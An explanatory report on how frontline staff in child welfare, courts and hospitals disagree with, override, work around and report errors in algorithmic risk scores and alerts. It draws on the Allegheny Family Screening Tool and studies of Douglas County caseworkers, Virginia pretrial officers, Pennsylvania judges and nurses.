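# How frontline staff experience and report failures of algorithmic decision-support tools

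## Risk scores, overrides and failures

A decision-support tool is software that gives a score, an alert or a recommendation to the person making a decision. Hospitals use these tools to warn nurses about patients who may be getting worse, courts to advise judges on which defendants may miss a hearing, and child-protection agencies to help hotline staff choose which reports to investigate. Frontline staff, meaning the people who use the output on individual cases and their immediate supervisors, are often the first to see a tool go wrong. Learning from what they see first requires a few distinctions, above all between a person disagreeing with a tool and the tool failing.

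Many of these tools produce a risk score, a number that ranks a case by the predicted chance of a specific outcome within a set period. This method was earlier called actuarial risk assessment. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) explains that an actuarial tool relies on associations between an outcome and recorded risk factors, whereas in clinical assessment an expert judges the risk directly. Decision support combines the two, and the person using the tool remains responsible for the decision.

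An agency turns a risk score into a recommendation by setting a threshold and deciding what happens when a score crosses it. Often the software then fills in a default decision, which staff must take an extra step to change. Developers fit the score to data, but managers set the threshold and the default as policy and can change either without changing the model. A worker who complains about "the algorithm" may mean the score, the threshold or the default, and each needs a different fix.

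### One call through the Allegheny tool

Researchers have studied the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) extensively, and it will be the recurring example here. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced it at its child-welfare hotline in August 2016. Staff there "screen in" a report when they open an investigation and "screen out" the rest.

State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse but lets it dismiss "general protective services" reports, which concern a risk of harm, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) in its summary of an evaluation of the AFST. The score is meant to inform the decision whether to dismiss these reports, which made up 11,751 of the hotline's 15,768 referrals in 2017.

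*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union, describes a hypothetical family with three children, aged 5, 10 and 15. If a teacher calls to report that the five-year-old keeps coming to school hungry, the call screener records the allegation, checks the details with the caller and against official records, and adds anyone else who lives in the household. She looks up the family in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from many public services, including child welfare and the county jail. Once the referral is complete, she generates the score with a click.

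For each child, the model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The software turns that probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers five percent of the child records on which the developers tested the model, so a 20 places a child in the top five percent of that group. The ACLU points out that even children with the highest score are removed from home less than half the time.

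The three children in the example score 5, 10 and 18. The tool applies the highest score to the whole referral, so the screener sees only the 18, even though the teacher called about the child who scored 5.

*Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, April 2024) gives the thresholds that determine what the screener sees. A score of 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16 in the household, triggers the "high-risk protocol", which shows the screener that label instead of the number and preselects screen-in. A score of 1 to 12, with every child aged seven or older, triggers the "low-risk protocol" and preselects screen-out. Any other referral shows the number and no default. The family in the example falls under the high-risk protocol. If the eldest child had scored 12, the screener would have seen a 12 and no default,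 because the youngest is under seven.

The screener then passes the referral to a supervisor with a recommendation and, according to *AI Mismatches* (2025), says whether she agrees with the score. The supervisor makes the decision and can accept the default with no extra work. To screen this family out, the supervisor has to override the default, which required a written justification under the county's 2019 rules. If the supervisor screens the family in, the investigator who visits never sees the score.

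These thresholds have changed. The first version of the tool labelled referrals with a removal score of 18 or more "mandatory screen-in", though supervisors could override this. In November 2018, the second version added a low-risk default for referrals that scored under 11 and in which every child was at least 12 years old. A referral that scored 12 and involved one eight-year-old would have had no default in 2019 but would have defaulted to screen-out in 2024.

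The tool appears to still be in use. In October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described it in the present tense, but the page is undated. The county may have changed the thresholds again since April 2024.

It is hard to tell how much the default adds to the score's influence on decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Among referrals that met the mandatory threshold, the share that staff screened in rose from 58 to 71 percent. But the score and the default were introduced together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services said in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) that the defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model".

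### Disagreement, override, wrong score, bad outcome

People who discuss these tools often use four ideas as if they were one.

A disagreement occurs when a staff member's judgment differs from the tool's output, whatever the final decision. It may leave no trace in the file. One Allegheny worker, quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), objected that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found the same complaint in verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers who departed from a score said the algorithm gave too much weight to history and particular risk factors and lacked information about the context. They paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded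 those in the middle, where a disagreement is least likely to show.

An override is a recorded decision against the tool's recommendation, so an agency's choice of defaults limits how many overrides its records can contain. Under the first version of the AFST, staff screened in 31 percent of low-scoring referrals. None of those decisions counted as an override, because the low-risk default did not yet exist.

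Staff can override a risk score they agree with. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that risk is one of several considerations, alongside resources, recent investigations and what the caller said. A supervisor can accept that a family is high-risk and still screen the call out because an investigator visited last week. Disagreement also occurs without an override. When a screener thinks the label is mistaken but the supervisor follows it, the file shows a routine screen-in.

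A risk score is wrong if it rates a case too high or too low given the facts on the day of the call. Some wrong scores come from faulty inputs. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledged in 2019 that its record-matching misses some duplicates, so a score can leave out records filed under a person's second identity number. Staff can resolve an input error by correcting the record and running the tool again. A score can also be wrong when the software works as designed, because the model has no input for a fact that matters. Someone then has to judge how much that fact would have changed the risk, and reasonable people may disagree.

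In either case, the score should be judged against the outcome it predicts. The county's web page describes that outcome as harm to the child, while its 2024 paper describes it as removal from home. If the outcome is removal, a screener who believes that a low-scoring child is in danger, but that no judge would order a removal, has found a limit of the tool rather than a wrong score.

A bad outcome for a child is weak evidence that a single score was wrong. Removal follows a score of 20, the highest, less than half the time, so most families with that score will look like false alarms in hindsight even when the tool works as its designers intended. Among the lowest-risk referrals that staff screened in before the AFST existed, about one percent led to placement in care within two years, and a low score could have been sound even for those families.

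### Why an override rate is not an error rate

The table crosses the quality of the score with what staff did. The examples are invented, and each concerns a referral with a default.

| | Staff follow the default | Staff override the default |
|---|---|---|
| **Score right** | Several recent and accurate reports put a family at 19. The supervisor screens the call in. | A 15-year-old with a long child-welfare history brings the family to 18. The allegation sounds minor, and the supervisor screens the call out. |
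| **Score wrong** | A duplicate record hides earlier reports, and the family scores 6. The supervisor accepts the screen-out. | The same family scores 6, but the screener finds the second record. The supervisor screens the call in. |

The 15-year-old's case fits a wider pattern. While the first version was in use, supervisors screened in only 61 percent of "mandatory" referrals. One reason, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, was that many of these children were older and the allegations did not feel like abuse or neglect to the screening staff. The county responded with hospital data showing that such children do face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. This is good evidence for the group's scores, but it does not show that each override was a mistake. A supervisor could believe the score and still think an investigation was the wrong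 response. The county itself wondered whether support outside the child-protection system would suit these teenagers better.

An override rate adds up both cells in the right-hand column. Let *w* be the share of recommendations that rest on a wrong score, *a* the share of those that staff override, and *b* the share of sound recommendations that staff override. The override rate is then

*r* = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

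An agency that only counts overrides knows *r* but none of the other three. Suppose two offices each receive 100 high-risk defaults, 30 of them based on wrong scores, and each overrides 30. Both report an override rate of 30 percent, but one may have caught every error while the other may have followed all 30 wrong scores and overridden 30 correct ones.

An early software fault in the AFST displayed some miscalculated scores, which gave researchers a rare chance to compare how often staff overrode wrong and correct labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff screened in 66 percent of all referrals with the mandatory label, an override rate of 34 percent. Among referrals that carried the label only because of the fault, staff screened in 57 percent and overrode 43 percent. Staff could evidently tell wrong labels from correct ones to some degree, but they still followed more than half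 of the wrong ones and overrode many correct ones, about 33 percent if one label in ten was wrong.

Even *r* varies with the period and the counting method. The county's figure of 61 percent implies an override rate of 39 percent, while an early study cited in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' 2024 paper put the rate at about a quarter.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

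The table shows two kinds of mistake, known as automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a wrong output despite available contradicting information. It includes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the tool raised no flag, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a mistaken flag. The supervisor who accepts the 6 in the table may be making an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a useful output, typically after seeing the tool make mistakes.

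These are tendencies, and establishing one takes many cases. A single override of a sound score doesn't prove aversion, for the reasons the teenagers illustrate, and following a score doesn't prove trust in it.

In the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, complex tasks and time pressure increase automation bias, and social accountability reduces it. People rely less on a tool after seeing it repeat a mistake, but having some control over its output counters that effect. Much of the research on automation bias concerns cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a true answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts, such as sales or rearrest, where any forecaster will sometimes be wrong. So there is little reason to expect a nurse with an alert about a patient's present condition to err in the same way as a call screener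 with a two-year prediction. The direction of the error can also matter. In Maryland, judges tended to follow sentencing recommendations for violent offences that were mistakenly too lenient and to discount those that were mistakenly too harsh.

### Facts that never enter the model

Frontline staff can know facts about a case that the tool's calculation leaves out. The AFST works from administrative records. Its second version added variables about the current allegation, at the screeners' request, but a coded allegation contains much less detail than a caller's account. A screener may learn on the phone that the father with the jail record moved out in the spring, or that a grandmother now looks after the children. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), which drew on observations of and interviews with AFST users, found that they used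 such details to build causal accounts of a family. Testing the model on historical data will not reveal these omissions, because the test data lacks the same facts. Screeners can also open the underlying records and notice entries that the software has misread. In surveys for the county's early evaluation, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they frequently did. These answers show only that screeners disagreed with scores, so the case records would be needed to determine how many scores were wrong.

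## What staff do when a score looks wrong

Staff who doubt a score can follow it anyway, override it, or respond in a way that isn't counted as an override. Four studies of American courts and child-welfare agencies show this range. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman used recordings of caseworkers as they opened the score. The other three studies rely more on interviews. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, spoke to 74 people involved in pretrial risk assessment, most of them in Virginia, where pretrial officers interview defendants in jail and advise the court on releasing them. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 Pennsylvania judges about a sentencing tool. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, report on two years of fieldwork at a Wisconsin agency that manages foster care.

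| Response | Observed example | What the file shows |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the score anyway | A Virginia officer never overrides, believing that the tool works best if staff leave its results alone (Riley). | Agreement |
| Override it | Another officer recommends against bail for people charged with child sex offences, whatever the tool's recommendation (Riley). | An override with a written reason |
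| Ignore it | A judge had no idea where on the sentencing form the recommendation appeared (Pruss). | Nothing |
| Comply only on paper | A Virginia agency passes on every recommendation with a disclaimer that it is not the staff's opinion (Riley). | The recommendation and a standard disclaimer |
| Work around it | A consultant edits a child's needs scores ahead of a depression that returns every holiday season (Saxena and Guha). | An ordinary-looking score |
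| Ask a colleague | A team surprised by a score of 20 messaged the colleagues who were handling the child's open case (Wildeman). | At most, a message |
| Report it | A pretrial manager asked his sheriff to stop jail staff from obstructing the interviews that the tool depends on (Riley). | Whatever the recipient wrote down |

Overriding the score is the only response that reliably leaves a record that someone disagreed. An agency can learn about the others only by watching staff work or asking them.

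### Inside the Douglas County meetings

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of maltreatment to assign for investigation. In a randomised trial, the county showed some teams a new risk score, the Douglas County Decision Aide, and withheld it from others. The county videotaped 52 meetings, and 41 of the recordings were usable. These 41 cover 207 referrals, only some of which went to a team that could see the score.

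The Decision Aide draws on 460 variables and, like the AFST, scores a child's chance of removal within two years from 1 to 20. At the time, a score below 9 meant a chance of less than 5 percent, and a score of 20 meant a 35 percent chance. The score did not require the team to take any action, and the model used no information from the current report.

The team read the family's history, then the new report, and discussed what to do before opening the score and making a final decision. A referral took 12 minutes on average, though one took 40. Caseworkers had usually formed a view before they saw the score, and often had a number in mind. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8, a colleague said 15, and the first stuck with 8. Allegheny's screeners play similar guessing games with the AFST.

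Discussion ended when the score matched the team's view, and Wildeman and his co-authors found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. This is a serious gap if staff are supposed to catch errors, because a team and a tool can be wrong in the same direction.

Caseworkers dismissed mid-range scores because these did not help them decide whether to investigate. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage behind each score, so a team could have agreed on a level of risk that justified an investigation. Nobody discussed the percentages, perhaps because they differed little in the middle of the scale. The caseworkers' complaint was that a 12 was not useful, and the score may still have been accurate.

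When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they looked for the fault in the tool. Some thought it gave too much weight to history. One team screened out a referral that scored 19 because the concerns about the parents' substance use were old and the agency had already investigated them. Others blamed a single factor. One team attributed a high score to alcohol, but the parents had reportedly been sober for two weeks. Caseworkers also pointed to context the tool lacked. In four cases they defended a screen-out by noting that the family already had a social worker or that a parent had a referral to a substance-abuse counsellor.

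These explanations were partly guesswork. The caseworkers had three hours of training, which did not cover the technical details, and some admitted that they had not read the materials. They had learned in training that the score did not account for the current report, and they were right about that. But one caseworker attributed a low score to a family history of a single drink-driving charge, when the model did not use parents' criminal records. A caseworker can correctly notice that a score is off but misidentify the reason, so an explanation like this is worth checking against the model's inputs.

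The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker urged the others to take the uncertainty about the child's cuts more seriously. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker was no longer comfortable screening it out, and the team proposed merging the two referrals into one investigation.

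Wildeman and his co-authors also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations, and found no statistically significant association. In a logistic regression, each extra point on the score multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 0.98 (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). They take this as confirmation that caseworkers kept to their own decisions.

The transcripts are better evidence for that than the regression. With a standard error of 0.04, the odds could still rise by about 6 percent per point, which would compound to nearly 80 percent over ten points. The regression also can't show whether the score influenced decisions. If caseworkers and the model had independently flagged the same families, scores and investigations would have risen together even if nobody had used the score. The wider trial tested influence more directly by comparing teams with and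 without the score. It suggested that teams with access were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases.

These findings come from one county and an early version of a tool that has since changed. The caseworkers knew about the cameras, and one remarked that researchers were watching them. But they did not know what the researchers wanted to find out, and they made small talk, so they probably were not censoring themselves heavily. The order in which they worked may limit the findings more. People who have just reached a decision by arguing with colleagues have a position to defend, whereas an Allegheny supervisor who opens a high-risk referral finds the decision already filled in.

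### Judges who never look

Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument estimates whether a defendant will be reconvicted within three years of release, but judges never see the estimate. Since July 2020, their sentencing forms have shown "Additional Information" for defendants at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. The state's Sentencing Commission, which developed the tool, wanted "Additional Information" to prompt judges to order a pre-sentence report, which might identify candidates for an alternative sentence.

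Only two of the 15 judges Pruss interviewed said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected whether they ordered a report. She had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in such tools than most judges. The Commission's own data also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

The judges mostly found the recommendation useless. They already had habits for when to order a report. Nearly half found the reports themselves unhelpful, because in many counties a judge can learn the same things by talking to the defendant. Many also knew little about the tool. One didn't believe that the county used it and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

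These judges had no score to assess, so none of them was reacting to a wrong one. An earlier design had displayed the score, but the Commission removed it after receiving more than 100 public submissions, most of them hostile, between 2017 and 2019. Pruss attributes the tool's disuse to those concessions, to county habits and to poor communication with judges. She discloses that she has attended rallies with a group that campaigned against the tool, and she argues for abolishing such instruments. The interviews alone are not enough to justify abolition, but the Commission's figures support her finding that the tool had no effect.

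### Changing the answers to change the score

The Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument adds up points for facts such as employment and past drug abuse, converts the total into a risk level, and combines that level with the charge to recommend release or detention. A pretrial officer who disagrees can record an override and give the court a short written reason. Under state guidelines, officers should override no more than 15 percent of recommendations.

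Officers can avoid that limit by leaving the recommendation in place and adding remarks about "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances. They can also change the answers. One officer told Riley that when a defendant was on the cusp of a recommendation, the officer would "go back and play with" the entries for employment and drug history to see whether the result changed. If it did, they sometimes let the change stand. Riley classes both practices as overrides, but they are workarounds because neither produces a recorded decision against the tool. A changed entry is especially hard to detect because the file shows an officer agreeing with an ordinary score.

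Some of the formal overrides had little to do with the score's accuracy. One officer recommended detention for homeless heroin users because she feared they would die if released, a danger the tool's definition of risk leaves out. Another recommended detention in rape cases to avoid blame for a later offence, preferring that the judge take responsibility for any release.

In Wisconsin, caseworkers alter answers about children's mental health on the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), which they have to complete. Its 104 items were designed to help professionals discuss a child's care, but an algorithm now uses the answers to recommend mental-health services and a level of foster home, and to set the foster parents' payment.

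According to Saxena and Guha, caseworkers exaggerate a child's needs when the payment would be too low to keep a good foster home going. They also adjust the answers when the algorithm recommends a residential centre that has no free place. Experienced staff show newcomers how to do this without raising suspicion. Saxena and Guha call these changes "repair work" because caseworkers make them mainly to get the system to work for the child. Some changes serve other interests, though. One supervisor described foster parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child and demanded the same for the next. The altered answers no longer describe the child's needs, so they will mislead anyone who later uses them to evaluate the tool.

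The same staff readily used another tool, 7ei, which the agency had developed itself. A team scores each case in seven areas, including the child's relationships and emotional regulation, and a drop in scores prompts a consultation with a clinical supervisor. The tool does not set payments, and the agency supported it with training and regular meetings. The two tools differed in all these ways at once, so the comparison cannot show which difference led staff to use 7ei. Only two of the 20 people interviewed were case managers, and most of the others were supervisors or consultants.

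### Alerts on the ward

A hospital alert usually concerns a patient's present condition, so staff can check it at the bedside. For *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 nurses and nine consultants (senior doctors) at three English hospital trusts, and observed staff at two of them. The alerts they studied warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or of a patient getting worse. One emergency consultant described opening the patient's chart to see which observations had triggered the alert and whether they fitted how the patient looked. Junior staff more often responded to an alert by investigating further and calling someone senior.

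Doctors also object to alerts that are correct but come too late to be useful. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* surveyed 80 trainee doctors, of whom 52.5 percent found both the sepsis alert and its advice tool unhelpful. Of the 67 who criticised at least one tool, about three-quarters said that the tools often flagged patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and 69 percent said that patients with sepsis already had the right orders in place. A doctor might dismiss the alert in either case, but the alert is wrong only in the first. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, one clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* often disagreed with the sepsis flag and could not recall ever catching a new case because of it.

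Nurses who disagree with a score sometimes wait before acting on it. *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement* describes nurses who paused to gather more information when an early-warning system required them to escalate a patient's care. Some of them neither wrote this down nor told the relevant colleagues. The pause may have been sound judgment, but to anyone reading the file it would look like a failure to follow the protocol.

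### Who has to agree to an override

A Pennsylvania judge can disregard the sentencing tool without telling anyone. A Virginia officer has to give a reason, and the state questioned but did not sanction one officer who overrode the tool freely. A Douglas County team has to reach a consensus, and one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its screen-out "because of the score". Lazzarino and colleagues describe stricter hospital software, with "hard-stop" alerts that can prevent a user from continuing until a third party, such as a senior clinician, overrides them.

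Staff resort to workarounds in places where overriding is difficult, such as Virginia, with its 15 percent limit, and Wisconsin, where staff said they had to use the foster-care level that the algorithm recommended. But Riley also found workarounds in places with no formal override policy. In one, the head of pretrial services brought cake to the judges' meetings and arranged for the judges to receive written narratives from her supervisors alongside the score. None of these researchers compared the same staff under different override rules, so the effect of the rules on workarounds remains uncertain.

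Time pressure can make staff more or less likely to rely on a tool. One emergency consultant, responsible for 60 patients at once, relied on the alerts to see where the danger was. A Pennsylvania judge refused to follow a computer's recommendation to order a report because the defendant would spend another eight weeks in jail waiting for it.

Status affects how openly people can disagree. One judge told Pruss that they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nurses have less freedom to disagree. A nurse quoted in *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, a review of earlier research, wanted someone senior to support them when a doctor scolded them for calling the emergency team.

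### Whether staff "resist" algorithms

Earlier research on police and courts described professionals who resisted new tools by delaying their use or corrupting the data, because they feared surveillance or a loss of discretion. Resistance here means opposing the tool's role in one's work. Some staff in these studies did resist, but resistance explains only a small part of what staff did.

Wildeman and his co-authors found no overt resistance in Douglas County, where caseworkers opened the scores as instructed. The researchers suggest that the tool may have been too new to provoke opposition, or that caseworkers, who tend not to stay long in the job, were in too weak a position to resist.

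About half of the Pennsylvania judges worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity, and some disliked any limit on their discretion. But a narrow majority supported using risk tools at some stage of a criminal case, and one self-described "cheerleader" for them preferred the more detailed assessment that the judge's own county used. Pruss still describes the judges' disuse of the tool as a form of professional resistance. That use of "resistance" is broad enough to include judges who object to prediction on principle as well as those who cannot find the recommendation on the form.

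*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* reports a survey of 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital in early 2025. It classed 32 percent as resistant to AI alerts, 41 percent as balanced and 27 percent as inclined to trust them too much. Most of these nurses were therefore not classed as resistant, but the groups are based on what nurses said about themselves, and the researchers did not observe any overrides.

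The remedy depends on why staff do not follow an output. Clearer information might help a judge who has never noticed the recommendation, but it would not help a caseworker who changes a child's score because the residential centre is full.

### Complaints that reached someone

Few people in these studies took a problem to anyone who could fix it. One Douglas County caseworker said the tool had a problem if a child's death in the family did not produce a high score, but Wildeman and his colleagues don't describe anyone reporting a faulty score to the county or the developers. The Virginia manager who approached his sheriff concluded that little could be done, partly because the jail was too far from the sheriff's office for supervisors to oversee its staff. Pennsylvania's probation officers warned the Sentencing Commission in public testimony that its tool would add to their workload, but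 the Commission introduced it without giving them more resources. Allegheny's call screeners had more success when they asked for variables about the current allegation.

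## Why staff stop questioning scores or reporting errors

Allegheny's call screeners once persuaded the county to change its model, but about five years after the county introduced the tool, some of them had given up sending comments about it. Kawakami and colleagues learned this on two visits to the hotline office within two weeks. They spent about 37.5 hours on observations and interviews, and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. They observed screeners taking 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the score, and two supervisors making 14 decisions.

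All 13 participants were screeners or supervisors, so the study shows how the county's oversight looked to the people under it. The researchers left the speaker's participant code off some of the most sensitive quotations. This protected people in a small office, but readers can't count how many of them described pressure from management or a hostile reply.

### What the county told its screeners

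Most participants knew very little about how the score worked, even after years of using it. They remembered training on how to run and view it, but few recalled anyone telling them which factors the model used or how it weighted them. One screener asked the interviewer to explain the tool.

The county deliberately limited this information because the tool's designers and administrators worried that staff who knew the inputs would enter data strategically to get the score they wanted. The fear was reasonable, since some staff in Virginia and Wisconsin did this.

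Withholding the information may not have worked. The county had published documentation of the model online, so a determined screener could have looked up the inputs. Staff who lacked the information also acted on guesses. One participant, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, didn't want to "go super crazy on allegations" if that would raise the score unfairly. Kawakami and colleagues doubt that the policy achieved its aim, though they had no office with fuller disclosure for comparison.

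Screeners taught themselves instead, through their guessing games and by discussing surprising scores with colleagues at nearby desks. Some experimented by running the score without one family member, then adding that person back and running it again. The difference showed how much that person's records affected that family's score. Staff couldn't test much else this way, because the tool reads the saved referral and larger changes would have made the record less accurate.

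Staff were partly right about what affected the score. They thought that repeated referrals raised it, and the model does give past referrals a positive weight. They also thought that reports with more people in them scored higher, which is true for parents and alleged perpetrators, but additional children lower the score. Some still believed that welfare benefits counted, although the model had stopped using those records in November 2018. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect, then added new ones to an existing case and saw the score go up.

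Mistaken beliefs about how a tool works make it harder to report an error well. If a screener writes that a score is too high because the family receives benefits, an analyst can correctly answer that the model ignores benefits and close the matter, even if the score is too high for some other reason. Staff who don't know how a tool normally behaves will also struggle to recognise a malfunction. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change in the inputs, and had no way to tell why.

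In a 2026 survey described in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 60 percent of nurses with some exposure to AI said their employer hadn't trained them adequately.

### The extra work of disagreeing

Supervisors in Allegheny must explain an override in writing. The tool's designers wanted this extra effort to make staff reflect before departing from the default, and they also meant the text box as a place to flag scores that might be wrong. Written reasons can also show whether a supervisor doubted the score or overrode it for another reason.

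Staff found it tedious to write reasons for overriding a high-risk label and saw no value in it. Kawakami and colleagues concluded that people may sometimes follow a label they disagree with to avoid the writing, though nobody measured how often this happens. Because the requirement applies only to overrides, it doesn't make supervisors reflect before accepting a wrong score. An agency could encourage that by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where supervisors accept the default.

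Nurses described a similar burden in Black Book Research's August 2026 poll of 202 nurses. According to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*, 57 percent said they had to produce extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 58 percent said they spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff.

The poll is reasonable evidence that some nurses have these problems, but weak evidence of how many do. Black Book is a commercial company that describes itself in its *Nurses Week Report* as an independent market research and public opinion firm. TechTarget doesn't explain how the nurses were recruited, and even a random sample of 202 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points. The respondents may also have been unusually heavy users of AI. In the poll, 77 percent used AI within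 health records and decision-support workflows, while only 25 percent of nurses in the other 2026 survey had personally used AI tools at work in the past 30 days. Different wording may explain part of that gap, since a nurse might not think of a built-in alert as an AI tool she has "used".

### Fear of being counted as non-compliant

Allegheny's analytics team held monthly meetings that covered how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol. Some participants had attended these meetings and others had only heard about them. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but staff felt they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. One supervisor said that "someone's watching" to make sure most high-risk referrals go to investigation.

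The county had good reason to look at override counts. Supervisors had overridden many correct labels under the first version of the tool, and if staff ignore sound warnings, some high-risk children will go without a visit. The county also wanted consistency, and one screener thought decisions had become more consistent since the tool arrived. But counting overrides serves neither aim well when staff know that someone is counting but don't know what separates a good override from a bad one.

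Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes agreed with a score against their own judgment. One supervisor said screeners asked whether they had to assign a high-risk referral when the allegation was minor. The supervisor would talk it through with them, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

The researchers also observed this pressure directly. A screener who had said that the score never changed a recommendation saw a high score and switched from screen-out to screen-in. "I have to recommend it", the screener explained, although the score was too low to trigger the mandatory protocol. This is only one case, but it is better evidence than the interviews alone because the screener's behaviour differed from their account. It also suggests that interviewers who only ask staff whether a score influences them will underestimate its influence.

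Decisions made this way hide evidence about the tool. Investigators complained to one supervisor about referrals that the supervisor had screened in under pressure. Investigators are well placed to notice when a visit was wasted on a family with no apparent safety problem, but they never see the score, so they can't tell whether a high-risk label led to the visit. Because they don't see the score, the supervisor also found it hard to explain the decision to them.

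Pressure also distorts the override rate. For example, if 20 of 100 high-risk defaults rest on wrong scores, and staff override 12 of those and 16 of the 80 sound ones, the override rate is 28 percent and staff follow eight wrong scores. If pressure from management then halves both kinds of override, the rate falls to 14 percent. A manager could easily read that as growing trust in the tool, but staff now follow 14 wrong scores instead of eight. They also override eight fewer sound defaults, which is a gain. Whether the change is good for children depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which the override rate doesn't measure.

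A case from UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento shows how a similar fear can affect a nurse. Becker's Hospital Review summarised it in 2023 from a Wall Street Journal report. An alert told Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse, that a patient of hers had sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong and did not account for his leukaemia. As she understood the rules, she had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, despite the risk of infection and the added cost, and the test came back negative.

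The hospital disputed her account of the rules. It told the Journal that the protocol was recommended rather than required, and that it didn't discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care". It said a nurse with strong doubts should use her clinical judgment and contact the physician.

The negative test supports Beebe's view of the patient, but it doesn't show who was right about the rules. Even if the hospital described its policy accurately, Beebe acted on the policy as she understood it, and a permissive rule won't produce many overrides if nurses don't know about it or don't believe it. The hospital's reply also leaves part of her complaint unanswered, because a nurse who has to contact a doctor before skipping a test can still avoid that extra step by following the alert.

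National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed 1,042 nurses at around the same time. According to Becker's, 24 percent said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of that group, 17 percent said they could override the algorithm, 31 percent said they could not, and 34 percent said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. Those last three percentages come from about 250 people. The union also has a position to defend. Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes it as one of the earliest and most forceful labour voices against workplace AI, although the union doesn't reject the technology outright. The survey also records what nurses think the rules are, and the dispute at UC Davis was over what the rules actually were.

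In the more recent Black Book poll, only 38 percent of respondents felt safe overriding AI, and 33 percent said they were less willing to report near misses, which are errors caught before they harm a patient. About half said that managers used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching, and 52 percent had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags. The poll measured managers' use of AI output and the reluctance to report at the same time, so it can't show that one caused the other, although TechTarget presents the reluctance as a result of how managers use the output. The respondents who didn't report feeling safe overriding AI were not necessarily afraid, since some nurses may have been unsure or rarely had anything to override.

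Some staff don't object because they don't see a problem. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses often trusted the algorithm over their own observations. Protecting nurses from discipline would not lead them to question alerts they already trust.

### No reply, or a reply that defends the score

Staff in Allegheny could send questions and comments to the people who maintained the tool. One supervisor's messages usually went unacknowledged, and the supervisor came to see writing them as a waste of time. Another participant said there was "no point" in giving feedback.

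Both screeners and supervisors described some of the replies they did receive as unhelpful, dismissive or even hostile. One participant complained that "we are told why we're wrong", when staff might have noticed something the algorithm had missed. Some people stopped sending feedback after such exchanges.

The county may well have been right about many of these scores. One supervisor thought scores were obviously wrong when a 15- or 16-year-old was scored high-risk and the only allegation was truancy. The county could have given an accurate and useful answer by citing its hospital data on such teenagers.

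But that answer would not address the supervisor's concern if the supervisor had spotted a mistake in one teenager's record, or thought an investigation was a poor response to missed school. Even a true reply can leave staff feeling that nobody listened. Whoever replies needs to find out what the comment was about, and needs management's permission to admit when the model is wrong.

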